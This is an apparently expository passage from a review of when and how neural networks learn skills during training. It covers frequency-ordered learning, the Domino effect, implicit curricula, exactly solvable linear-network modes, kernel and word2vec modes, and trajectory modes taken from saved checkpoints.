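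The first experiment used 64 parities with no hierarchy, so they differed only in frequency. The network generally learned the more common ones earlier. The rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, where −1 would mean it learned them exactly from most to least common and 0 would mean no relation. Four repeats gave values from −0.77 to −0.63, so frequency explains much of the order but not all of it.

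They then used a two-level hierarchy and varied how often the data asked for children relative to parents. In three runs at each setting, the network eventually learned all 48 functions:

| How often the data ask for a child, relative to its parent | Children learned before their parents |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

A finished network's accuracy would therefore not show which order it had followed. The order doesn't fully show the method either, since a network that learns the parent first may still compute the child from scratch. In a separate hierarchy of 60 functions, frequency again explained most of the timing, and each extra level added about 14% to the learning time. That is a modest effect, much weaker than a strict requirement to learn parents first.

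When a task depends on several quanta, its loss can also fall in steps. For a NAND of two random inputs, the lowest possible loss is 0.81 bits if the network can compute neither input. If it can compute one, the answer is certain when that input is 0 and equally likely to be 0 or 1 when that input is 1, so the lowest possible loss is 0.5 bits. In one run, a task's loss stayed near 0.5 bits from about step 750, when the network had learned one of the two parities, until it learned the other more than 10,000 steps later. Minniti and colleagues note that these loss levels don't prove that the network computes the answer in those two parts.

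They also looked for quanta in a small transformer that converts digits into English number names, such as "three hundred forty six". For each prediction and each interval between checkpoints, they estimated how much the training updates had reduced the loss. They then searched for groups of predictions that improved together, with no partial membership. This gave 13 groups and, unlike Michaud and colleagues' clusters, showed when each one improved. Three made nearly all their progress before the first saved checkpoint, and the others did so between about 250 and 1,500 steps.

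The all-or-nothing rule lost a lot of information. On predictions held back from the search, the groups explained 45 to 53 percent of the variation in estimated progress, depending on the layer. A decomposition without that rule but with the same number of components explained 75 to 79 percent. The groups can only improve, so they cannot represent updates that made predictions worse, which made up about a fifth of the estimated effect by size. Minniti and colleagues have not yet tried the method on natural language.

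A second network built from the groups agreed with the transformer on 84.7% of predictions. Cutting connections between the groups made this second network much worse, so it depends on those connections, but the original transformer might work differently.

### Skills that compete for training steps

In both theories, if two skills are equally complex, the time to learn each is inversely proportional to how often the data need it. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, solve a simplified version of the parity problem in which this is exactly true. Each skill has two parameters, and its strength is their product, so growth in one speeds up growth in the other. As a fraction of its final value, the strength of skill k at time t is

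$$\frac{1}{1+C\,e^{-c\,p_k t}}$$

where C depends on the starting strength and c on the learning rate and the scale of the target. The curve is S-shaped and reaches one half at time ln(C)/(c p_k), so a skill that is ten times rarer takes ten times as long.

A real network also has to learn which bits matter. Nam and colleagues accounted for this by adding one constant to the formula, which they fitted to a two-layer network learning a single skill. Without further fitting, the formula predicted roughly when a network would begin to learn each of five skills. The real network took longer than predicted to finish learning each one, because its neurons learned their parts of a skill at different speeds.

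This kind of prediction works when skills don't interfere with one another. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times rarer than the other. The network took only about twice as long to learn the rare task as the common one, and made rapid progress on it only after it had learned the common one. They call this the Domino effect.

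Whether a network makes progress on a rare skill before it has learned a common one can depend on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. SignGD, a simple alternative, changes every parameter by the same amount and uses only the gradient's sign to set the direction. Suppose a common skill contributes (1, −1) to the gradient of two parameters, and a rare one contributes (−0.1, −0.1). The total is (0.9, −1.1), whose signs match those of the common skill, so SignGD makes no progress on the rare one. Once the network has learned the common skill, only (−0.1, −0.1) remains, and SignGD moves both parameters by the full amount. Under plain gradient descent, the rare skill would have progressed from the start, but at a tenth of the speed.

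The Domino model is an idealised version in which each skill takes the same time and starts when the previous one ends. The table compares the two theories with the exponent of −0.81 that Michaud and colleagues measured, for α = 0.4 and a first skill that takes 100 steps:

| Skill | Frequency relative to the first | Steps if time ∝ 1/p | Steps if time ∝ p^−0.81 | Steps in the Domino model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
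| 1st | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10th | 1/25 | 2,500 | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| 100th | 1/630 | 63,000 | 18,500 | 10,000 |

The skills are learned in the same order in all three columns, but at very different times. In Liu and colleagues' simplified model, Adam, a widely used optimizer, lies between plain gradient descent and SignGD, which fits the intermediate result. The time at which a network learns a skill is therefore a poor measure of how rare or difficult the skill is, unless one also knows how the optimizer works. The Domino model is limited by its assumption that each skill is far more common than the next. With α = 0.4, neighbouring skills far down the list are almost equally common.

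The theories also make different predictions about scaling laws. If the exponent for parameters is α, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of α/(α+1), which is always smaller, while the Domino model predicts that the two exponents are equal. The re-estimated Chinchilla formula has exponents of 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, whereas the quantization model would predict 0.26 for data. Liu and colleagues point out that this favours the Domino model, though they don't claim that the model fully describes how language models scale. The original Chinchilla exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, were closer to the quantization model's prediction, so correcting the fitting procedure changed which theory looked better.

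### From word frequencies to longer sequences

Researchers can also test a model's outputs at successive checkpoints without relying on theory. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* does this with n-grams, which are sequences of n words. A 1-gram predictor uses only how common each word is, so after "I like my coffee with cream and", it would predict "the" or some other very common word. A 5-gram predictor uses the previous four words. It counts how often each word follows "coffee with cream and" in the training text, so it should predict "sugar".

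The study covers 1,418 checkpoints from three kinds of model (transformers, Mamba and RWKV) with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The researchers compared the probabilities each checkpoint gave to about 78,000 words with those from n-grams of one to five words. In all three kinds of model, the predictions first came to resemble word frequencies, then 2-grams, then longer n-grams in turn. As the resemblance to longer n-grams grew, the resemblance to shorter ones declined, and it declined more in larger models.

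The researchers then tried to predict the models' log-probabilities from three quantities: the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and how similar its meaning was to that of the words before it. When word frequency had its greatest influence, these quantities explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation, depending on the model. The figure later fell but stayed above 50 percent, even for the largest models. Simple statistics of the text can therefore account for almost all of a very early checkpoint's predictions. The unexplained share grows most in the largest models, at about the time those models pull ahead on standard benchmarks.

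These phases occurred in the same order in every model, but at different times. Models trained on about 0.5 million tokens per step generally reached them in fewer steps than the Pythia models, which were trained on about 2 million tokens per step. The number of tokens processed therefore doesn't determine when each phase occurs.

These results don't fit the quantization model well, because in that model a network keeps each skill as it adds new ones, whereas here the predictions move towards word frequencies and then away again. The network may still have a mechanism for word frequencies that other mechanisms outweigh, or it may have replaced that mechanism. Correlations between outputs can't show which happened, or whether the network computes n-grams at all.

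### A shared order of learning, and its dependence on the threshold

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* uses 91 small tasks to test skills that are easier to recognise than n-gram statistics. Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, making a noun plural or naming a country's capital. The other 38 combine simple tasks, for example translating a word into French and then converting it to upper case. The researchers' Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis is that models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills before their combinations, even though the training data arrive in no planned order.

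The study tested nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and recorded the first checkpoint at which each task passed 80% accuracy. The models learned copying first, simple string operations and finding facts in a passage early, and arithmetic with several steps late. The rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Those pairs include a tenth model, Pythia 2.8B, which has duplicated checkpoints in some public copies. Including it makes little difference, because a check on the 36 pairs without it gave 0.79 with a slightly stricter 80% rule and 0.86 with a 50% threshold.

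The evidence that parts come before combinations is more mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task emerged no earlier than its parts. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three before both. Ties count toward the 54, and because checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, a combined task could emerge well before its parts and still be recorded as a tie. The parts usually come first but don't have to, as in hierarchical sparse parity.

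The agreement between models also depends heavily on the definition of emergence. The researchers tried a relative threshold, which a task passes when it reaches a fixed fraction of the model's own best accuracy on it. The average correlation then fell to 0.53 for half of the best accuracy and 0.50 for 80% of it. An invented example shows how the two definitions can reverse an order:

| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Passes 50% accuracy | Passes 80% of its best |
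|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 20% | 60% | 90% | 100% | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 |
| Translation | 10% | 35% | 40% | 40% | Never | Checkpoint 2 |

The model learns copying first and never learns translation if we use the absolute threshold, but it learns translation first if we use the relative threshold, because it soon gets as good at translation as it ever will.

The researchers prefer absolute thresholds. With a relative threshold, a weak model can reach 80% of a very low best score without being able to do the task usefully. They suggest that an absolute threshold is closer to the point where the underlying computation starts to work. Relative thresholds are also sensitive to noise when the best score is low. One task has only five questions, so a single answer changes its accuracy by 20 percentage points.

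But an absolute threshold depends on both how early a model improves at a task and how good it eventually becomes. Hard tasks pass the threshold late or never, even if the model starts improving at them early. Tasks that never pass are tied for last, so models' rankings also match when the models fail the same tasks. Much of the 0.81 could therefore come from the same tasks being hard for different models.

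The individual pairs of models are consistent with this. For Pythia 1.4B and the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the correlation is 0.72 with an absolute threshold of 50% but only 0.09 with a relative threshold of half the best accuracy. For two similar models, Pythia 410M and 1.4B, the figures are 0.91 and 0.87. The study therefore provides good evidence that models reach a given accuracy on these tasks in a similar order, but much weaker evidence that they make their progress on them in the same order. A claim about the "order of learning" needs to include the threshold, because the result can depend heavily on it.

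The researchers also asked whether a model's activations contain information about when it learned a task. To get one vector per task, they averaged the activations just before the answer over prompts that the model answered correctly. They then left out one combined task at a time and predicted its accuracy curve from those of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. The squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, averaged over the held-out tasks, ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models.

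A correlation can be high even if the predicted curve is too high or too low, so it is useful to check the average error too, which ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error for OLMo 2 13B rose from 0.10 to 0.24, although the squared correlation hardly changed. Other combined tasks evidently contain information about a combination that its parts lack. The method needs correct answers to build a task's vector, so it can reconstruct how a model learned a skill it already has but can't forecast a skill that no available model has.

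All these tests show when a model learns a skill only if somebody chose to test that skill. None of the 91 tasks involves closing a bracket, for example, so the study would not detect it if a model learned to do so at 30 billion tokens.

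## Modes in networks whose training can be solved exactly

For a few very simple networks, we can calculate from the training data what the network will learn and when, without choosing skills to test. The best-known example is a two-layer linear network. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli published a solution for this network in 2014. Their 2018 paper, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, builds on that solution to explain why a learner might tell animals from plants before it tells birds from fish.

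### How a two-layer linear network learns a mode

A linear network only multiplies its input by matrices of weights. With two layers, its output for an input x is W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute the same thing, so the second layer doesn't let the network compute any new functions, but it does change how the network learns.

If we train the network on squared error with very small steps, its weights change according to

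$$\tau\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^{\top}\left(\Sigma^{yx}-W_2W_1\Sigma^{x}\right),\qquad \tau\frac{dW_2}{dt}=\left(\Sigma^{yx}-W_2W_1\Sigma^{x}\right)W_1^{\top}$$

Here Σ^yx is the matrix of correlations between outputs and inputs in the training data, and Σ^x is the matrix of correlations between pairs of inputs. The time constant τ increases as the learning rate decreases. The difference in brackets measures the network's remaining error, and each layer's update multiplies it by the other layer's weights.

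Because the two layers affect each other, these equations are hard to solve in general. They become easy under two conditions. The inputs must be whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, so that Σ^x is the identity matrix. The initial weights must also be small and aligned with the data modes, which are the terms in the singular value decomposition

$$\Sigma^{yx}=\sum_k s_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

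Mode k pairs the input pattern v_k with the output pattern u_k, and s_k is its strength. In an aligned network, each mode has its own channel through the hidden layer. The first layer picks up the input pattern with weight c, and the second layer produces the output pattern with weight d. Patterns from different modes are at right angles, so the channels don't interfere with one another, and each one obeys

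$$\tau\frac{dc}{dt}=d\,(s-cd),\qquad \tau\frac{dd}{dt}=c\,(s-cd)$$

The mode's strength in the network is a = cd. If c and d start equal they stay equal, and the product rule gives

$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=(c^2+d^2)(s-a)=2a(s-a)$$

Growth is slow while a is small, because each weight's update is proportional to the other weight. It slows down again as a approaches s. The ratio a/(s − a) grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, so with a starting strength of a₀ the solution and the time to reach half strength are

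$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0},\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln\left(\frac{s}{a_0}-1\right)$$

The curve is S-shaped, like the curves for skills in Nam and colleagues' model, where each skill's strength is also a product of two parameters.

In a one-layer network, the growth of a mode's weight b doesn't depend on a second weight. It follows τ db/dt = s − b, where s is the strength of the mode, so starting from zero, b reaches half its final value at time τ ln 2, or about 0.69τ, whatever the value of s.

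Suppose the data have two modes, with strengths 3 and 1, and both start at strength 0.001 in the two-layer network. The network has half learned the stronger mode by 1.33τ and the weaker one by 3.45τ. The table gives each mode's strength in the network as a share of its final value.

| Time | Two layers, strength 3 | Two layers, strength 1 | One layer, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1τ | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
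| 2τ | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3τ | 100% | 29% | 95% |
| 4τ | 100% | 75% | 98% |
| 5τ | 100% | 96% | 99% |

At 2τ, the two-layer network has almost finished learning one mode and barely started on the other, while the one-layer network has made equal progress on both. A network with more than one layer can therefore learn in stages even though the data never change and every unit is linear.

The loss also falls in stages. If the loss is half the average squared error, learning a mode of strength s reduces it by s²/2, so the two drops are 4.5 and 0.5. Unlike in the earlier example with brackets and names, we can calculate the size of each drop from the training data in advance, so we can tell which mode caused it.

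When the network learns each mode also depends on the initial weights. If both modes start at a millionth instead of a thousandth, the half-way times become 2.49τ and 6.91τ. If the weaker mode starts at 0.1 and the stronger one at 0.001, the network has half learned the weaker mode at 1.10τ, before the stronger one. The data determine the order only if the modes start at similarly small values.

### Animals before birds

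Saxe and colleagues illustrate data modes with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Here is a version of their example:

| | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network receives an item's name, with a separate input unit for each item, and has to predict the item's properties. If we add up the updates from all four items, the inputs count as whitened and the table is Σ^yx. The table has four modes. The half-way times below again assume a starting strength of 0.001.

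| Strength | Pattern in the items | Pattern in the properties | Half learned at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.65 | all four alike | all properties, but mainly "grows" | 1.49τ |
| 1.73 | animals against plants | mainly "moves" against "has roots" | 2.15τ |
| 1 | canary against salmon | "flies" against "swims" | 3.45τ |
| 1 | oak against rose | "has bark" against "has petals" | 3.45τ |

The network first learns what all living things have in common, then separates animals from plants, and finally separates the two animals from each other and the two plants from each other. This is called progressive differentiation. The theory predicts what the network learns and when. We also know that the network uses what it has learned, because a mode's strength is measured in the map from inputs to outputs.

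A network can make wrong predictions while some of its modes are only partly learned. Its prediction that a salmon flies is the sum of the modes' contributions. When fully learned, the first two modes contribute 0.25 each, because living things, and animals in particular, sometimes fly. The canary–salmon mode contributes −0.5, for a correct total of 0. The network learns that mode later, so the prediction rises to about 0.38 at 2.6τ before falling back. A one-layer network that starts from zero makes equal progress on every mode, so the contributions always cancel and the prediction stays at 0.

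To check that the order of learning did not come from one small table, Saxe and colleagues studied data from simulated evolution, in which each property passes down a family tree and has a small chance of changing along each branch. They calculated that the modes of such data follow the branches of the tree, with the broadest distinctions strongest. But a distinction's strength, rather than its breadth, determines how early the network learns it. When they made categories at a middle level, such as birds and fish, very dissimilar to one another, the distinctions between those categories became stronger and the network learned them sooner.

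### What the calculation assumes

The result depends on several conditions:

- The network is linear, so it can never learn a rule such as "A or B, but not both".
- The loss is ordinary squared error. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the same equations to a simplified model of next-token prediction, and shows that a weighted version of squared error makes the model learn all the modes at the same time. The order therefore depends on the loss as well as the data.
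- The inputs are whitened. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, use a more general solution, which works when Σ^x and Σ^yx share their input patterns. If λ is a mode's strength in Σ^yx and δ is the variance of its input pattern, the mode grows at a rate set by λ and ends at λ/δ. Two modes can therefore end up equally strong but develop at different times, because one has inputs that vary more in the data.
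- The initial weights are small and aligned with the modes.
- The training steps are very small, and the data stay the same throughout.

Training a language model breaks most of these conditions. Saxe and colleagues defend the theory by comparing it with a nonlinear network that learned the properties of plants and animals in McClelland's earlier research. That network also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. They compare two pictures of how the internal representations spread apart, so the comparison supports the predicted order but doesn't test the predicted times.

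### Kernel modes in very wide networks

In Jarvis and colleagues' solution for a one-layer network with inputs that aren't whitened, the error along each input pattern shrinks as exp(−δt/τ), where δ measures how much the inputs vary along that pattern. The speed depends only on this variation, so the correct answers affect what the network has to learn but not how fast it learns.

Very wide nonlinear networks behave similarly. With enough parameters and a suitable scaling, each parameter has to change only slightly to fit the data, so the network stays almost linear in its parameters. A training step on one example then changes the prediction for another by an amount that stays nearly constant throughout training. The kernel is a table of these influences, with a row and a column for each example. Its entries are inner products of gradients, much like the similarities that Michaud and colleagues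 used to cluster tokens.

If K is the kernel and e lists the network's current errors on all the examples, then

$$\tau\frac{de}{dt}=-Ke$$

The eigenvectors of K are patterns across the examples, and the error along each one shrinks exponentially at a rate given by its eigenvalue. Suppose there are two similar examples, each with an influence of 1 on itself and 0.8 on the other. The average of their errors shrinks at a rate of 1.8, and the difference at a rate of 0.2. The network halves the average error in 0.39τ but takes 3.5τ to halve the difference, so it learns what the two answers have in common well before it learns how they differ.

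For inputs spread evenly around a circle, these kernel modes are sine and cosine waves, and in common architectures the lowest-frequency waves have the largest eigenvalues. Such networks therefore fit broad trends before fine detail, which is called spectral bias. Kernel modes can be used to tell when the network learns each pattern in the function it computes. They depend on the architecture, the initial weights and the inputs, so unlike data modes, they would stay the same if the labels were shuffled.

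Because the kernel stays fixed, the theory doesn't cover changes in the network's features. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alternating Gradient Flows* that two-layer networks enter this regime when their initial weights are very large, and that plateaus and sudden drops in the loss appear when those weights are very small. The two-layer linear network with a starting strength of 0.001 is an example of the second case.

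### Readable modes in word vectors

The linear theory has also worked on real text. Word2vec is an older method that gives every word a vector, trained so that words which often occur near each other have vectors with a large inner product. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, changed it in two ways to make it solvable. They replaced the loss with an approximation that is accurate for small vectors, and they weighted pairs of words so that common pairs don't dominate. With W as the matrix of word vectors, training then amounts to minimising the squared difference between WWᵀ and a fixed table M. One choice of weights gives the entries

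$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\left(P_{ij}+P_iP_j\right)}$$

where P_ij is how often words i and j occur together, and P_iP_j is how often they would do so by chance. The entry is 0 for a pair that meets exactly as often as chance predicts, 1 for a pair that meets three times as often, and −2 for a pair that never meets.

The model learns the eigenvectors of M one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest eigenvalue, and the strength of each follows the same S-shaped curve as before. Karkada and colleagues relaxed the assumption about alignment. They derived, though not yet with full rigour, that very small random weights line up with the eigenvectors while the strengths are still tiny, after which the simple solution applies.

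They tested the theory on two billion tokens of Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. To see what a mode contained, they listed the words with vectors closest to it. The first mode had names such as "jones", "scott" and "frank", which fits Wikipedia's many biographies. The second had "government", "council" and "national", and the third had words about location such as "adjacent" and "located". Another of the first dozen or so was about war. By the hundredth mode the lists no longer made sense, with "doctor", "bar", "lives", "disc" and "oregon" together.

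The simplified model completed 65.1% of a standard set of analogies, against 68.0% for word2vec, and the two learned similar modes at similar stages. For this model, researchers can work out from word counts alone which topics it will learn and in what order, although somebody still has to read the lists to recognise them as topics. Word2vec ignores word order and has no attention, so the result doesn't carry over directly to transformers, and studying the modes of natural text in a modern language model requires other tools.

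### Plateaus and drops in nonlinear networks

Researchers have tried to explain stage-like learning in nonlinear networks through saddle points. At a saddle point the gradient is zero, but moving the weights in some directions would lower the loss. Training slows down near a saddle point and speeds up after leaving it, so a network that passes from one saddle to the next has a loss curve shaped like a staircase.

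Kunin and colleagues describe this process for two-layer networks with small initial weights. They call a neuron dormant while its weights are too small to affect the output, and active after that. Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output would best match the remaining error. They call the quality of this match the neuron's utility. The neuron also grows, at a rate that increases with its utility, but the loss hardly changes.
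2. One neuron becomes large enough to matter, and the loss drops. The active neurons adjust together until they can't reduce the loss any further, which leaves a new error for the dormant neurons to match.

The length of a plateau depends on how many weights are multiplied together. Suppose a neuron with a constant utility of 1 grows from a size of 0.01 to 1. This takes 2.3 units of time if the neuron's output is a product of two weights, as in the linear network, and 33 units if it is a product of three.

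At each drop in the loss, a fully connected linear network learns a data mode. A simple linear transformer that learns to do regression from examples in its context instead learns a principal component, a direction in which the inputs vary a lot. Kunin and colleagues also analysed a nonlinear network that learns addition on a clock face with p hours, so that with 20 hours, 13 + 9 = 2. They represented each number by shifting a template by that many places. In one experiment, the template consisted of three cosine waves with sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in that order, and the theory puts the three drops in the loss at 5, 1.25 and 0.31.

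Kunin and colleagues proved that their description becomes exact as the initial weights shrink to zero, but only for diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own pair of weights. They conjecture that the same holds for fully connected linear networks, and their simulations support this. In every case they had to work out the utility by hand for a particular architecture and dataset, which nobody can yet do for a language model trained on text.

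Standard networks don't start with tiny weights, so their neurons influence one another from the beginning. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* that learning in stages can still occur. Their network learns a function that depends on only a small number, r, of the many directions in its input space. For example, |x₁| + |x₂| depends on only two directions, however many other inputs the network receives.

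The network first fits the function's average value, then finds the plane that contains x₁ and x₂, and finally finds the two directions within that plane. The plane is easier to find than the directions because it shows up in simpler statistics. The second-order part of the function is proportional to x₁² + x₂², apart from a constant. This has the same value everywhere on a circle around the origin, so it can reveal the plane but not the directions within it. The fourth-order part involves x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, which on the unit circle is 1 at (1, 0) but 0.5 halfway between the axes, so it can reveal where the axes are. The three stages end at times that scale roughly as 1/r, 1 and r.

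Once this network has fitted the average, the total size of its weights stays nearly constant, so some neurons can grow only as others shrink. The proof requires normally distributed inputs and a slightly modified form of gradient flow, but ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages in Zhou and colleagues' simulations. They also note that methods with a fixed kernel need far more examples for problems of this kind, because these methods can't adapt their features to the few directions that matter.

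### When a mode is not a concept

A mode need not correspond to a concept, even in the animal table, where the modes are easy to name. The last two modes in that table are not unique. The canary–salmon and oak–rose modes have the same strength, so the decomposition works equally well if we replace them with their sum and difference, scaled to length 1. One of the new modes separates the canary and the oak from the salmon and the rose, and pairs this with "flies" and "has bark" against "swims" and "has petals". This grouping is not a natural concept, but the new pair of modes describes the same network at every step of training. The data determine only that the network learns the canary–salmon and oak–rose distinctions together.

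Exact ties are rare in real data, but near-ties cause almost the same trouble. Consider two tables of associations between two inputs and two outputs:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.01&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1.005&0.005\\0.005&1.005\end{pmatrix}$$

Both tables have modes with strengths 1.01 and 1. In the first table, each mode involves a single input. In the second, one mode is the sum of the inputs and the other is their difference. Corresponding entries in the two tables differ by at most 0.005, so a slightly different sample of the data could change what both modes appear to mean. Clock addition has a similar problem if each number gets its own input unit, as in most experiments. Every wave then has the same size, so Kunin and colleagues' rule doesn't predict which waves the network will learn first.

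Modes must also be at right angles to one another, which human concepts needn't be. Jarvis and colleagues show that a mode can therefore combine things that a person would keep apart. In one of their datasets, eight objects differ in size, shape and colour, and each has its own position. The network has to produce some outputs that follow from the shared features and one memorised output for each object. The strongest data mode connects both kinds of input to both kinds of output, so the network learns the general rule and associations with individual objects at exactly the same pace. Jarvis and colleagues prove that this happens for every dataset in the family they studied, unless the architecture sends the two kinds of information through completely separate parts of the network.

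They found a related effect in a nonlinear network trained on images of three handwritten digits side by side. It was trained to classify each digit and also the whole number, from 0 to 999, as one of a thousand categories. When the two tasks shared layers, the error on single digits could not fall to its final level until the error on whole numbers was low. This network also performed worse on new images than one with separate layers for each task.

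A category can also be too weak to have a mode of its own. Saxe and colleagues considered 1,000 items with 1,600 properties and a small category hidden among them. Suppose the category's properties occur in 60% of its members, and properties otherwise occur in 20% of cases. By their formula, a category with 40 members and 40 typical properties is just strong enough for the network to learn. With 30 members, it would fall below the threshold and the network would not learn it as a category.

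Other concepts are spread over several modes, so although the model learns each mode at a definite time, it doesn't learn the whole concept at one time. Karkada and colleagues studied tense using pairs of words such as "went" and "going", where the difference between the two words' vectors represents the change of tense. Each difference came mainly from a handful of modes, some of them related to history and change over time. As the model learned more modes, the part that the differences had in common became clearer, until later modes added noise that partly obscured it.

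Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) derived a similar rise and fall exactly in *How are linear representations learned?* Their data consist of red and blue squares and circles. They ask whether the hidden layer represents the difference between a square and a circle by the same direction for red shapes as for blue ones. This depends on two modes. One separates squares from circles, and the other separates red squares and blue circles from blue squares and red circles. If the second mode has ν times the strength of the first in the hidden layer, the cosine of the angle between the two directions is

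$$\alpha=\frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}$$

An α of 1 means that the directions are identical. If ν is 1/3 in both the inputs and the targets, α ends at 0.5. If the initial weights are also small enough, the network learns the shape mode first, and α rises close to 1 before falling to 0.5. A probe trained to recognise shapes from red examples would then work better on blue ones in the middle of training than at the end. The calculation assumes that the output layer adjusts instantly, but Yang and colleagues also saw α rise and then fall in a nonlinear network trained on pictures of coloured objects.

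Even learning one simple thing can take two modes. Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues (2026), in *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models*, studied flow matching, a way to train generative models. The model learns a velocity for every point in space, and these velocities carry random starting points to places where real data would lie. Their data form several clusters of different sizes, and a two-layer linear network has to rotate each starting cluster by a quarter turn onto its target. (They call the clusters modes, but they are groups of data points and not parts of a decomposition.)

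A rotation needs two singular directions, and the network learns them at different times. When a cluster moves along a quarter circle, its points lie mostly near the diagonal between the start and the target, so the inputs vary much more along the diagonal than across it, by a ratio of about 4.5 to 1 if we ignore the spread within a cluster. The network learns the response to the diagonal first, which produces a shear instead of a rotation and moves the cluster's centre only part of the way. The centre's overlap with the target stays at π/4, about 0.79, until the network learns the second direction and completes the turn.

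For the linear network, the time to learn a cluster is inversely proportional to its share of the data. In a nonlinear version, the time for the smallest cluster grew more slowly as its share shrank, in proportion to the share to the power −0.72. This exponent is similar to the −0.81 that Michaud and colleagues measured for parity tasks. The measured learning time also depends on the overlap threshold, because the linear network reaches an overlap of 0.7 before the plateau but 0.9 only after it.

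## Modes extracted from a recorded training run

Researchers can save checkpoints during training and look for patterns in them afterwards, though nobody can yet calculate from a body of text which modes a modern language model will learn. In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) looks for trajectory modes, the directions in which many parameters moved together, and works out how movement along each one changed the model's outputs. Kangaslahti and colleagues instead split the loss on each example along chosen directions in parameter space and group the examples that improved at the same time.

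### From parameter updates to changes in output

Honarvar starts with the updates between neighbouring checkpoints. If θ_t lists all the parameters at checkpoint t, the update is v_t = θ_{t+1} − θ_t. A table V holds the whole run, with a column for each update and a row for each parameter. The singular value decomposition of V gives the trajectory modes u_k, as directions of length 1. The amplitude a_{k,t} measures how far the parameters moved along mode k during update t, and together the modes reproduce every update exactly:

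$$a_{k,t}=u_k^{\top}v_t,\qquad v_t=\sum_k a_{k,t}\,u_k$$

This describes only the parameters. The link to the outputs is the Jacobian, J(x, θ), a table of how fast each output for input x changes with each parameter. Multiplying J by u_k gives the effect of moving one unit along mode k, and multiplying that by the amplitude gives the mode's contribution, g. The contributions of all modes, added up along the whole run, approximate the total change in the output f:

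$$g_{k,t}(x)=a_{k,t}\,J(x,\theta_t)\,u_k,\qquad f(x,\theta_T)-f(x,\theta_0)\approx\sum_t\sum_k g_{k,t}(x)$$

The sum is approximate because the Jacobian changes between checkpoints. For larger models, Honarvar evaluates the Jacobian at several points on the straight line between consecutive checkpoints, which makes the error very small.

The last step measures how concentrated the change is. It squares each mode's total contribution, sums the squares over inputs and outputs, and divides by the sum for all modes to get that mode's share, ρ_k. The participation ratio, 1/Σρ_k², then gives an effective number of modes. It is 2 for two modes with equal shares and 1.22 when the shares are 90% and 10%.

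Here is an invented run with two parameters, p and q, and three checkpoints: (1, 1), (3, 2) and (4, 4). The network's output is the product pq, which rises from 1 to 6 to 16. The two updates are (2, 1) and (1, 2). Their modes are (1, 1)/√2, in which both parameters rise together, and (1, −1)/√2, in which one rises as the other falls. The table uses the Jacobian halfway through each update, which gives the exact change in output for a product of two parameters.

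| | First update | Second update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude of mode 1 | 2.12 | 2.12 | |
| Amplitude of mode 2 | 0.71 | −0.71 | |
| Contribution of mode 1 to the output | 5.25 | 9.75 | 15 |
| Contribution of mode 2 to the output | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Actual change in the output | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Mode 1 has the same amplitude in both updates but almost twice the effect in the second, because the product is more sensitive when p and q are larger. If we used the Jacobian from the first checkpoint for both updates, we would predict a total change of 6 instead of 15. This approximation would be accurate in the very wide networks that kernel theory describes, because their Jacobian hardly changes.

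A mode's share of the movement is also a poor guide to its effect on the output. Mode 1 has 90% of the squared movement in this run, but if the output were p − q instead of pq, only mode 2 would change it.

### Removing a mode during training

Honarvar first tried the method on small networks that learn a sine curve. Ten modes reproduced the accumulated change in the output with an R² of 0.998 after 20,000 passes through the data. R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction, 0 for one no better than a constant, and negative for anything worse. Ten random directions did badly, but this is a weak comparison because random directions in parameter space capture little of the actual movement.

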